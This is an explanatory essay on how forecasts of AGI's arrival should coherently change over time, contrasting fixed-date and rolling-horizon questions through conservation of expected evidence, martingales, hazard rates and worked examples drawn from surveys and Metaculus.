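# Fixed-date and rolling-horizon AI forecasts: when a predictable change is legitimate

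## What do AI forecast questions ask, and what does coherence require of the answers?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Researchers, company heads and forecasting platforms publish predictions of when it will arrive, which may take the form of a probability of AGI by 2030, a probability of AGI within ten years, a calendar date, or a number of years from now. Many people also state a "p(doom)", their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some of these figures change simply because time passes, even if the forecaster makes no mistakes. So whether a steady drift in one direction suggests that the forecaster is learning something, or is slow to learn it, depends on the form of the question.

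Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year, provided it has not already arrived. This belief determines her answer to every form of the question. Suppose a year then passes without AGI, and she learns nothing else relevant.

| Form | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | What the second number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI by 2030" (by the end of that year) | 34% | 27% | the same event, with a year less for it to happen |
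| "AGI within ten years" | 65% | 65% | a new event, with a deadline at the end of 2037 instead of 2036 |
| Median arrival date | mid-2033 | mid-2034 | a point on the calendar |
| "Years until AGI" (median) | 6.6 | 6.6 | a length of time, counted from a new starting point |

She still gives each coming year a 10% chance, but one of her answers has fallen, another has moved a year later, and two have not changed.

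### The four forms in real forecasts

A fixed-date question asks whether an event will happen by a named calendar date. For example, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) estimated "P(AGI by 2030)". Eight members gave probabilities between 20% and 40%, with a mean of 31%. They defined AGI as a system that can pass a Turing test with judges who try hard to identify the machine and a human competitor who is in the top 5% for knowledge and can consult experts.

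A rolling-horizon question asks whether an event will happen within a set time from now, so the deadline depends on when someone asks. For example, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked researchers, "How likely is it that HLMI exists: in 10 years?" The survey defined HLMI, or high-level machine intelligence, as unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI set.

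An arrival date is the calendar date on which the event happens, and forecasters usually summarise their beliefs about it with a median or a mean. A long-running public example is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which has its own criteria for what counts as a general AI system. The crowd's estimate was 15 April 2030 in early December 2026. An older copy of the page labelled the crowd's figure, then 4 April 2030, as a median and gave quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038, a spread of more than eleven years that the median alone does not show.

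Time remaining is the arrival date minus today's date. AI Impacts also asked for it, using the words "How many years until you expect" a 50% probability of HLMI existing. Press reports use the same form. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that the founder of Google DeepMind expects AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, in two to three years. If Hassabis repeated that forecast a year later, the arrival dates it implies would also be a year later.

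In principle one set of beliefs yields all four answers, so it should not matter which one a surveyor asks for, but in practice it matters a great deal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who were split at random into two halves. One half gave probabilities for set numbers of years ahead, and their answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away. The other half gave the number of years to set probabilities, and their answers put it 17 years away. (The paper calls the first wording "fixed-years", but the years are counted from the present, so these are rolling-horizon questions in the sense above.) Each respondent saw only one wording, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random halves of one population should roughly agree, and these differed by a factor of two. Anyone looking for changes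 between forecasts from different years should therefore compare only answers to the same wording.

### Conservation of expected evidence

A forecaster is coherent if her numbers obey the rules of probability, including the rule that her present probability equals her expectation of her later probability. This rule's popular name comes from Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Statisticians call it the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations, according to the LessWrong forum's reference entry, also titled *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

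The derivation takes two lines. Let H be the hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The top line is the law of total probability, which holds because H, if true, is true either with E or without it. The bottom line rewrites each term using the definition of conditional probability. P(H | E) is the probability she will hold if E turns up, and P(H | not-E) is the probability she will hold if it does not. The right-hand side weights each by her current probability of coming to hold it, so it is the expected value of her later probability. The left-hand side is the probability she holds now. The only further assumption is that she will move to P(H | E) when she learns E.

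This constrains only the average. In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Lewis (2023) describes a forecaster who, months before the 2022 French election, gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning. Because she thinks he is the favourite, she expects the next piece of news to favour him, which would raise her forecast to 63%. Bad news would surprise her more and lower it to 54%. If she thinks good news is twice as likely as bad, the average of her possible new forecasts is exactly 60% (2/3 × 63 + 1/3 × 54 = 60). So her forecast will probably rise, but that gives her no reason to raise it today.

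The LessWrong entry ends by advising anyone who can anticipate updating in a particular direction to update now. This is right if "anticipate" refers to the average of the possible updates, but wrong if it refers to the more likely direction, which is the reading Lewis argues against. The two differ for a fixed-date AI question, where the forecast will probably fall slightly but has a small chance of jumping to certainty.

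Mathematicians have a word for a sequence that obeys the rule at every step. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value:

E(X at t+1 | everything known at t) = X at t

Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, consider the probability that a fixed but unknown quantity falls below a chosen threshold. As information comes in, an ideal forecaster's probability is a martingale, so its changes have mean zero and are uncorrelated with one another, though they need not be symmetrical. The result covers "AGI by 2030" if the quantity is the arrival date and the threshold is the end of 2030. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) reached the same standard in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, showing that a rational forecaster's successive adjustments to a forecast of one event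 should fluctuate randomly. They examined about 1,200 real adjustments from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed new information slowly.

The rule holds only under conditions that AI forecasts often break:

- The event must stay the same, deadline included. Foster and Stine note of their sequences that "the target being forecast does not move".
- So must the definition. Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI and also about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two sound nearly equivalent, yet the researchers put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2047 and of full automation at 2116. A forecaster who drifts from one reading to the other can shift by decades without learning anything. Samotsvety told its members to apply their definition "in spirit", which is sensible but leaves some room for this.
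- The expectation is the forecaster's own. An onlooker who thinks good and bad news about Macron equally likely will expect the 60% forecaster to average 58.5% after the next item. He can foresee a fall that she cannot, and she is still coherent.
- She must forget nothing. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, require that each forecast use at least the information behind the earlier ones. She may ignore some of what is available to her, but she may not use a fact in March and drop it in April while it is still relevant.

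Crowd forecasts may not meet the last two conditions. The older copy of the Metaculus question lists 1,499 forecasters and the December 2026 copy lists about 1,900, so the two medians come from different groups of people, and the rule does not guarantee that the median will change as one person's forecast would.

### Arrival time, survival curve and hazard

The later calculations need three pieces of notation. Write T for the time at which AGI arrives, counted in years from today. The survival curve gives the probability that AGI has still not arrived after t years:

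S(t) = P(T > t)

This curve gives the answer to every form of the question. The probability of AGI by a deadline d years away is 1 − S(d), and the median is the time at which S falls to one half.

The hazard is the probability per year that AGI arrives now, given that it has not arrived yet. Counted in whole years, it is the share of the surviving probability that the coming year removes:

h(t) = (S(t) − S(t+1)) / S(t)

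With a hazard of 10% in every year, S(t) is 0.9 multiplied by itself t times.

| Years from now (t) | Not yet arrived, S(t) | Arrived, 1 − S(t) | Chance, seen from today, of arriving in that very year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 27.1% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 34.4% | 7.3% |
| 7 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 65.1% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 87.8% | 1.4% |

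The probabilities in the last column shrink even though the hazard stays at 10% a year. AGI can arrive in the tenth year only if it hasn't arrived in the previous nine, so a forecaster today multiplies the 10% by the probability that it hasn't. If she reaches the tenth year without AGI, her probability for that year will be the full 10%.

A constant hazard is a simplification, but forecasters use it. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a model of AGI development that treats each calendar year as one trial with the same chance of success. The model's user does not know this chance and has to estimate it from the years that have passed without AGI.

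A survival curve also doesn't have to fall to zero. Two of the eight Samotsvety forecasters gave no year by which AGI would be 90% likely, because they thought some other catastrophe might come first and put the probability of AGI ever arriving at between 80% and 90%. Their forecasts have median arrival dates (2034 and 2035) but no finite mean, because they assign some probability to AGI never arriving.

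### Coherent and calibrated

A forecaster is coherent if her probabilities are consistent with one another. She is calibrated if events happen as often as she predicts, for example if those she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be either without the other. Someone might give each of a hundred unrelated inventions a 10% yearly hazard and correctly work out all the consequences. Her forecasts would be coherent, but if only three of the inventions arrived in a typical year, the forecasts would be far too high.

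Forecasts can be calibrated on each day and still change predictably. Suppose a weather forecaster predicts Wednesday's rain on Monday from the barometer alone, then discards that reading and predicts again on Tuesday from the satellite picture alone. On each day, her forecasts can be right as often as stated, but anyone who kept the barometer reading could often predict which way she would revise. For this reason, Wilkinson and Ferro define calibration for a whole sequence of forecasts of one event, where each forecast has to take account of the earlier ones. They prove that a sequence meets this standard exactly when the forecasts, followed by the actual outcome, form a martingale. A coherent forecaster's probabilities form a martingale under her own beliefs, whereas a sequence calibrated in this sense forms one under the actual frequencies of events.

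Anyone can check a forecaster's stated AGI forecasts for coherence today, but checking calibration takes many resolved questions, and AGI arrives at most once. Samotsvety cites its members' track record, but adds that this record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within twelve months.

### Why a rolling series is not one martingale

The forecaster with the 10% hazard answers "65%" to "AGI within ten years" every January. Here are her probabilities for three deadlines as the years pass without AGI, with the rolling answers in bold.

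| Asked on 1 January | By the end of 2036 | By the end of 2037 | By the end of 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | **65.1%** | 68.6% | 71.8% |
| 2028 | 61.3% | **65.1%** | 68.6% |
| 2029 | 57.0% | 61.3% | **65.1%** |

Each column is one fixed-date series, which is a martingale once the branch in which AGI arrives is included. The rolling series runs down the diagonal, taking one value from each column. Conservation of expected evidence constrains changes down a column but not changes from one column to the next, because each column concerns a different event.

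The change from one January to the next therefore has two parts. The first is her revision of the probability of AGI by the end of 2037, which has an expected value of zero. The second is the probability she gave in January 2027 to AGI arriving during 2037, which is 3.5 percentage points and can never be negative. If an AGI that already exists counts as a "yes", she should expect next January's answer to average 68.6%, because there is a 10% chance that it will be 100% and a 90% chance that it will be 65.1%. If her answers were a martingale, the expected value would be 65.1%, the same as her January 2027 answer.

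Wilkinson and Ferro make a similar distinction between "fixed-event" and "rolling-event" sequences, but their rolling sequences are easier to check. Their forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, like someone who predicts tomorrow's temperature every evening. Ten-year AGI questions asked a year apart, however, share nine of their ten years, and unless AGI arrives sooner, nobody can score the January 2027 answer until 2037.

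The remedy is to convert each rolling answer's horizon to a calendar date before comparing it with another answer. Samotsvety did this in 2023, when it restated the deadline for its earlier forecast, a 32% chance of AGI "in the next 20 years", as late 2042. Its new averages were 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, which puts the chance by late 2042 near 50%. Samotsvety described the old figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones. Because this comparison uses late 2042 for both forecasts, none of the rise of nearly twenty percentage points comes from a moving window.

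## Why can a coherent forecast of "AGI by 2030" fall year after year?

A fixed calendar deadline removes the moving window, but the forecast can still drift. A coherent forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 may fall every January until it reaches zero, and she may know from the start that this will probably happen. Coherence only requires that her expected change be zero, and the small chance of a much larger rise balances the likely small fall.

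### A five-year deadline

On 1 January 2026, the forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year has five years left until the end of 2030. The probability that AGI arrives in none of them is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so her forecast of AGI by 2030 is 41%. If 2026 passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, four years are left, and her forecast drops to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

In January 2026 she can already work out both of the answers she might give a year later. There is a 10% chance that AGI will have arrived, which would make the answer 100%, and a 90% chance that the answer will be 34.4%:

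0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 34.4% = 41.0%

A fall is nine times as likely as a rise but only a ninth as large (6.6 percentage points against 59). The last column shows that the same balance holds at every later date, with the branch in which AGI has arrived counted as 100%.

| 1 January | Forecast if AGI has not arrived | Chance, seen from 2026, that it has not | Average over both branches |
|---|---|---|---|
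| 2026 | 41.0% | 100% | 41.0% |
| 2027 | 34.4% | 90.0% | 41.0% |
| 2028 | 27.1% | 81.0% | 41.0% |
| 2029 | 19.0% | 72.9% | 41.0% |
| 2030 | 10.0% | 65.6% | 41.0% |
| 2031 | 0% | 59.0% | 41.0% |

So in 59% of cases the forecast falls five times in a row and ends at zero. Anyone who looks up an "AGI by 2030" question while it is still open sees only a falling forecast, because the arrival of AGI would have closed the question.

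She should say 41% today, even though she will probably say 34% in a year. Suppose she said 34% now and, for $34, sold someone a contract that pays $100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. By her own beliefs, there is a 10% chance that the buyer will have $100 in a year and a 90% chance that the contract will then be worth $34.40. That averages $41, so she has given away $7. If she also adopted the later forecasts of 27% and 19% early, and kept going, she would end up saying 0% about an event that she thinks has a 41% chance. Lewis warns forecasters in general that going to 0 or 1 early, to "price in" later revisions, makes them overconfident rather than more accurate.

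### The rate of fall

The calculation works for any survival curve, not only one with a constant hazard. Let D be the deadline and t the present, and suppose that AGI has not arrived. The chance that it will miss the deadline is the chance of surviving to D, given survival to t, so her forecast is

p(t) = 1 − S(D) / S(t)

S(D) is a fixed number, while S(t) shrinks as time passes. Over a short interval dt it shrinks by the fraction h(t)dt, where h(t) is now the hazard at an instant, expressed as a yearly rate. (A 10% chance over a whole year corresponds to a rate of about 10.5%.) The ratio S(D)/S(t) therefore grows by that same fraction. Since the ratio equals 1 − p, the forecast falls at the rate

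dp/dt = −h(t)(1 − p)

The jump has to balance this. In the interval dt, AGI arrives with probability h(t)dt, and the forecast then rises by 1 − p. The expected gain is h(t)(1 − p)dt, which is exactly what the forecast loses over the interval if AGI does not arrive. (The correction for the small chance that it does arrive vanishes as dt shrinks.)

For whole years there is a simpler version:

next year's forecast = (p − h) / (1 − h)

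After a year without AGI, the forecaster subtracts h, the overall probability she had given to that year, from her earlier forecast p, then divides the result by 1 − h. With p at 41% and h at 10%, this again gives 34.4%. She can use an overall probability even if she is unsure of the true rate, as someone searching a desk may be unsure whether the letter is in any of its drawers.

Because the rate depends on 1 − p, the forecast falls faster as the deadline approaches. Her forecast loses 6.6 points in the first year and 10 in the last. The rate also depends on the current hazard, not the later hazard. A forecaster who thinks AGI is impossible before 2030, and puts all 41% on that year, should answer 41% every January from 2026 to 2030. Her forecast then falls to zero or rises to 100% within twelve months.

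### A market on a die

With AGI, someone can always suspect that the forecaster should have known better. A die removes the suspicion. Suppose someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day, and people trade a contract that pays $100 if a zero comes up within ten days. If no zero comes up, the correct price runs as follows:

$65, $61, $57, $52, $47, $41, $34, $27, $19, $10, $0

The price drops every day, even though everybody knows the odds and no news is possible. A trader who notices the pattern and bets against the contract gains nothing on average. On the first day he has a 90% chance of making $3.90 and a 10% chance of losing $34.90. On the last day he has a 90% chance of making $10 and a 10% chance of losing $90. On both days, the expected gain and loss cancel out.

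A coherent forecaster who updates at separate moments, such as once a year, can be confident that her forecast will fall below today's figure, but she cannot be certain. Pruss (2023) gives a short proof in *Predictability of future credence changes*. Suppose she were certain that her forecast would drop below today's figure at some update, and consider the first update at which it does. Her forecast is a martingale, so its expected value must equal today's figure even at an update chosen in this way. But every value it could take at that update is lower than today's figure, which is a contradiction. In the five-year example, she cannot be certain of a fall because there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives before she ever revises downwards.

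If she updates continuously, however, she can be certain that her forecast will fall at some point. Pruss uses a story by the philosopher Alan Hájek, in which a cable installer will come after 8 am and no later than 4 pm, with equal chances of morning and afternoon. Whenever he comes, there will first be a moment after 8 am when he has not, and at that moment "morning" is less likely than before. If every minute is equally likely and he has not come by 8:01, the probability of "morning" is 49.9%. The average is still 50%, because he had a 1 in 480 chance of coming in the first minute, which would have made "morning" certain. A forecaster who watches continuously for AGI is in the same position, so her forecast is sure to dip at least slightly below 41%.

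This has troubled some philosophers, because anyone who bets on the morning is certain to wish, for a while, that they had bet on the afternoon. Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff (2008), in *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox*, argue that the principle behind the puzzle, that people should avoid such certain frustration, is false. That seems right, because both bets have an even chance of winning even though the frustration is guaranteed.

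### What a flat forecast implies

If a year without AGI should lower the forecast by 6.6 points, then repeating 41% in January 2027 means becoming more optimistic about AGI. Keeping the forecast at 41% with four years left takes a yearly hazard of 12% instead of 10%. With three years left it takes 16%, with two years 23%, and with one year 41%. A forecaster who gives the same answer every January has quadrupled her hazard by the end. Encouraging news may have justified the increase, or she may have forgotten to lower her forecast as time passed. The only other legitimate explanation is that she never expected AGI in the early years.

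In 2011, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* reported the same figure in October 2023, and he gave it again in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. At a constant hazard, counting to the end of 2028, the passage of time alone would have lowered his forecast from 50% to about 19% by the 2023 interview and 12% by the 2025 one.

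Progress in AI since 2011 could easily have made up the difference. Legg may also have expected little from the 2010s, in which case the lost time would have lowered his probability much less than a constant hazard suggests. The definition may have changed too. The 2025 forecast was for "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while the 2023 report describes the 2011 forecast as one of AI close to average human intelligence. We can't tell from the repeated 50% alone how much each of these contributed.

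### The dispute over one-way revisions

The argument about whether good forecasts can drift began with forecasts about the war in Ukraine. On 28 February 2022, a few days after Russia invaded, forecasters on Metaculus gave Kyiv a 69% chance of falling by April. Two weeks later they gave it 14%, and the figure had dropped almost every day. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), compared this to a stock that declines for twenty days in a row, and said that someone ought to notice around day ten and bet against it. He wondered whether Metaculus was averaging in stale predictions, but the betting market Polymarket showed a similar pattern. He also considered that forecasters were too slow to update, or that Ukrainian propaganda was making them update too much. A reader then pointed out that a forecast of whether an iodine-131 nucleus will decay by 1 April would also fall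 steadily, unless the nucleus decayed and the forecast jumped to 100%.

The reader explained why the forecast dropped, but not why it dropped so far. At a constant hazard, a forecast of 69% with 32 days left becomes 48% with 18 days left. Lost time therefore accounts for about 21 of the 55 points, and the other 34 must come from news of the fighting, error, or an early expectation that Kyiv would fall within days if it fell at all. Over the same fortnight, the forecast that at least three of six big Ukrainian cities would fall by 1 June went from 71% to 70%. Lost time alone would have lowered it to 65%, so the smallness of this change also needs explaining.

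A month later Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-risk writer who popularised conservation of expected evidence, took a much stricter view. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) quotes him as saying that a slightly better Bayesian (someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability) spends a lifetime watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", while their own beliefs would follow "a random epistemic walk". Lewis read this as a general claim that steady one-way revision is a sign of poor updating. He answered that good forecasters produce this pattern on questions with deadlines, and compared it to financial options losing value as their expiry date approaches.

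Yudkowsky's remark is wrong as a general claim, and the die market is a counterexample. A symmetric random walk is only one kind of martingale, and coherence does not require a forecast to follow that kind.

Yudkowsky, however, was criticizing a forecast of when AI would arrive, not a deadline question. In a comment under Jotto999's post, he explains that he was reacting to a shift in Metaculus's AI forecasts to dates about five years earlier. That shift means the crowd had raised its probability of AI arriving by any given year in that range. Time passing without AI can only lower such a probability, so Lewis's point about deadlines does not justify the increase.

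Lewis also makes a broader argument, that "your current credence governs the bias in its expected future updates". He reasons that a forecast above 50% is more likely to end at 100% than at zero, so each small step should also be more likely to go up than down. This is often true, as in his French election example, but not always. The die contract starts at $65 and will probably pay out, yet it has a 90% chance of falling on the first day. Neither argument makes a long rise likely for a forecast that starts well below 50%.

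Coherence limits how likely a large rise can be. Suppose a forecaster at 10% believes she has a probability r of ever reaching 50%. If she stops forecasting when she gets there, her average final forecast is at least r × 50%. Coherence requires this average to equal 10%, so r is at most 20%. In general, the chance of rising from p to q is at most p/q. The same argument applied to "no AGI by the deadline" shows that the chance of falling from p to q is at most (1 − p)/(1 − q). A fall from 41% to 10% can therefore have a probability of up to 66%, and the five-year example reaches this limit. The Metaculus forecasters who said 69% for Kyiv should have given their forecast at most a 36% chance of ever falling to 14%, so the fall was somewhat surprising even for a deadline question.

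Yudkowsky's complaint is partly right. Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI risk, describes people who became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4. He grants that this makes sense if they had not expected AI to improve so much so soon. If they had expected it, they should already have been more worried. But it is hard to tell from the direction of the Metaculus crowd's moves whether it was making this mistake. Another commenter under Jotto999's post noted that the crowd's date for general AI was June 2036 at one point in July 2022 and July 2043 in September. The crowd's probability of general AI by mid-2036 therefore fell from 50% to a lower figure in about two months, and anyone who had bet on steady movement towards earlier dates would have been wrong.

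Lewis also doubts that being ahead of the crowd proves much. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd says 90% on ten questions, and a forecaster says 99% on all of them. Nine of the events happen, and each time she sees the crowd move towards her. Yet her Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better, is 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180, because the one miss raises her score relative to the crowd's by more than the nine successes lower it. Lewis would test for sluggish updating by checking, across many resolved questions, whether forecasters' first answers are well calibrated and their later ones increasingly underconfident.

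A commenter on Lewis's essay accepted that coherent forecasts can drift in one direction, but argued that drift is still evidence of sluggish updating, because sluggish updating is common and sluggish forecasters drift more often than coherent ones. The commenter guessed that seeing a drift might double the odds that the forecasters are sluggish, but said the figure was made up. Doubling even odds would give a two-in-three chance of sluggishness.

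The logic is sound, and the slow adjustments Nordhaus and Durlauf found in economic forecasts support the claim that sluggishness is common. But the doubling cannot apply to every deadline question. When time passes and nothing else happens, a coherent forecast is certain to fall, so a sluggish forecast cannot fall more often. A forecaster who neglects the lost time will lower the forecast too little or not at all, so a steady fall of the right size is evidence of good updating here. A drift counts against the forecaster when it is faster or slower than h(1 − p) and no news explains the gap, or when it goes up over a long stretch from a low start.

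Few real AI forecasts go a year without news, which affects how smoothly they should change. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa imagines a probability of AI catastrophe that starts at 50% and moves up or down by one point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. This takes 2,500 steps on average, because the variances of a martingale's separate changes add up to the variance of the final outcome. That variance is 0.25 here, and each one-point step contributes 0.0001. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, the probability moves nearly five times a week.

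A commenter replied with the example of a forecaster who also starts at 50% but spreads the probability evenly over the next ten years, with none afterwards, and gets no news. Her forecast falls by an average of a tenth of a percentage point a week, and it moves sharply only if the catastrophe happens. Both forecasters are coherent. The commenter and the original poster later agreed that the no-news model almost never fits a sufficiently smart forecaster, because relevant evidence about AI keeps coming in. An "AGI by 2030" forecast that falls smoothly therefore probably comes from someone who is adjusting correctly for the time that has passed but ignoring the news.

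## How should "AGI within ten years" change while AGI has not arrived?

The deadline for "AGI within ten years" moves with the calendar, so the probability has no reason to fall steadily while AGI has not arrived. Each year without AGI drops out of the ten-year window and a new year is added at the far end, so the probability can rise, fall or stay the same without any news.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe a puzzle in which two probabilities move in opposite directions. A woman is looking for a letter. Her assistant puts her letters in her desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. She opens the drawers one by one. After each empty drawer, how likely is it that the letter is in the desk, and how likely is it that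 it's in the next drawer?

One student solved this by imagining ten equally likely places, of which eight are drawers and two are outside the desk. Each empty drawer removes one place. After i empty drawers, 10 − i places remain, and 8 − i of them are drawers:

P(in the desk) = (8 − i) / (10 − i)

P(in the next drawer) = 1 / (10 − i)

| Empty drawers so far | In the desk | In the next drawer | In the next three drawers |
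|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 6 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

"In the desk" behaves like "AGI by 2030", because its deadline is always the eighth drawer. "In the next drawer" is a rolling-horizon question with a window of one drawer. The last column extends the original puzzle to a window of three drawers. That answer rises to double its starting value while at least three drawers are left, then falls because part of the window extends past the end of the desk.

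Falk and colleagues gave the desk puzzle, and a matching one about a late bus that may have stopped running, to 36 psychology undergraduates and 25 high-school seniors. Each student answered one question about the long-run chance and one about the next-step chance. Of the 61 students, 35 correctly judged that the long-run chance falls and 27 that the next-step chance rises, but only 12 got both right. None gave a correct set of three numbers for either question.

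Most of the errors came from keeping either the overall chance or the chance per drawer at its starting value, which students did in 81 of the 122 answers. Some repeated 80% however many drawers were empty. Others kept each drawer at 10%, so they subtracted ten percentage points from the desk's total for each empty drawer. Falk and colleagues suspect that the students thought of the probability as a property of the desk instead of a description of what they knew. All of the students had some exposure to statistics, and several seemed to be trying to avoid the gambler's fallacy by treating the drawers like independent coin tosses.

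Redrawing the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, greatly improved the answers. A third were then correct in one survey, and more than half in another. But none of the 163 students who went straight on to the bus puzzle solved it. This is a reason to distrust intuitions about AGI, since waiting for a technology is more like waiting for a bus than opening drawers. The surveys are old and the subjects were students, so the results show that the mistake is easy to make, but not that practised forecasters make it.

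### The rule for a moving window

Let H be the length of the window in years and R(t) the forecaster's probability, at time t, that AGI arrives within it. The formula for a fixed date still applies, with the deadline D replaced by t + H:

R(t) = 1 − S(t+H) / S(t)

Now let a short interval dt pass without AGI or other news. The window loses an interval at its near end, which lowers the answer by h(t)(1 − R)dt, exactly as it lowers a fixed-date forecast. It also gains an interval at its far end. AGI arrives in that new interval only if it has missed the rest of the window, which has probability 1 − R, and then arrives with probability h(t+H)dt. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives

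dR/dt = (1 − R) × [h(t+H) − h(t)]

(Differentiating S(t+H)/S(t) gives the same result, since S falls at the rate hS.) The ten-year probability rises if the hazard at the end of the window is higher than the hazard now, and falls if it is lower. The forecaster's present beliefs determine both hazards.

After each full year without AGI, she can update her chance of "no AGI in the window" by multiplying it by (1 − hazard of the year entering the window) and dividing it by (1 − hazard of the year that has passed).

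Suppose three forecasters all say 49% today. The first thinks the hazard is 2% this year and will rise by one percentage point a year. The second thinks it is 6.5% and will stay there. The third thinks it is 11% and will fall by one percentage point a year until it reaches 2%, where it will stay.

| Hazard | "Within ten years" today | After one empty year | After five empty years | Original deadline, after five empty years |
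|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 49% | 54% | 71% | 38% |
| Constant | 49% | 49% | 49% | 29% |
| Falling | 49% | 44% | 26% | 19% |

All three forecasters have lowered their probability of AGI by the original date, as they must. Their answers to the rolling question now differ by 45 points, although they have learned only that AGI has not arrived yet. A single forecast of "49% within ten years" is therefore not enough to judge whether 71% five years later is an overreaction to news or no reaction at all. That requires the forecaster's probability for at least one other horizon, such as "within five years", where these three differ (19%, 29% and 38%).

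Whether the answer rises or falls depends only on the hazard at the two ends of the window. A forecaster might expect the hazard to climb until 2035 and then decline at the same pace, perhaps because she thinks investment will peak around then. Her ten-year answer is highest in 2030, when the window runs from 2030 to 2040 and the hazards at its ends are equal. After that it falls, even though the hazard keeps rising for another five years. With a two-year window, her answer would keep rising until 2034.

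Reliability engineers have used the same idea for decades. *Revisiting Relations between Stochastic Ageing and Dependence for Exchangeable Lifetimes* (2019) defines a component as having an "increasing failure rate" if its chance of surviving a further fixed span never improves with age, whatever the span. With "arrival" in place of "failure", this is the rising case for every H. *On ageing properties of lifetime distributions* (Anakha and Chacko, 2021) lists the other shapes, including the hump, which engineers call an upside-down bathtub. It calls the constant case "no ageing", meaning that a component's age has no bearing on how much longer it will last. A forecaster who always answers "65% within ten years" is treating the wait for AGI in the same way.

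### Uncertainty about the hazard

A forecaster who knows the hazard learns nothing from an empty year. Few people would claim to know it for AGI.

Falk and colleagues also consider a version of the desk puzzle in which the woman forgets which drawers she has opened and picks one of the eight at random each time. If the letter is in the desk, each attempt has a one in eight chance of finding it, however many have failed. After seven failures, the chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped from 80% to 61%, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds has dropped from 10% to 7.6%. In the orderly search, the chance of success in the next drawer rose because having fewer drawers left outweighed the growing doubt that the letter was in the desk. In the random search, she always picks from all eight drawers, so each failure only adds to that doubt and lowers the chance that the next attempt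 succeeds.

For AGI, suppose the forecaster gives even odds to two possibilities. Either AGI is fairly easy and has a 20% hazard every year, or it is hard and has a 2% hazard every year. Within ten years it would arrive with probability 89% if it is easy and 18% if it is hard, so she says 54%. Five empty years have a probability of 33% if AGI is easy and 90% if it is hard. By Bayes' rule, her probability that it is easy falls from 50% to

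0.328 / (0.328 + 0.904) = 27%

and her ten-year answer falls to 0.27 × 89% + 0.73 × 18%, or about 37%.

| Empty years | Probability that AGI is easy | Chance of AGI in the coming year | "Within ten years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.0% | 54% |
| 5 | 27% | 6.8% | 37% |
| 10 | 12% | 4.1% | 27% |
| 20 | 2% | 2.3% | 19% |

Her answer falls by 17 points in five years although neither of the hazards she considers has changed. The fall slows as she becomes convinced that AGI is hard, and her answer never goes below 18%. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) states the general result that, with two constant hazards, the combined hazard declines towards the lower one.

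The uncertainty also lowers her answer on the first day. She puts the chance of AGI at 11% in the coming year and 54% within ten years. Someone certain that the hazard is 11% a year would say 69% within ten years. That forecaster uses 11% for every year of the window, while she uses a lower chance for later years, because if they arrive without AGI, AGI is probably hard.

Aircraft data show the same pattern. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes Proschan's study of air-conditioning failures on 17 Boeing 720s. He found no trend within each aircraft, and a constant failure rate fitted well. When he pooled the aircraft, the failure rate appeared to decline the longer a unit had been running, because the aircraft had different rates and the units that kept running came mostly from aircraft with low rates. An AGI forecaster, who has only one wait to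 observe, is like a mechanic with a single unit who doesn't know which aircraft it came from. The longer the unit runs, the more confident the mechanic should be that it came from an aircraft with a low failure rate.

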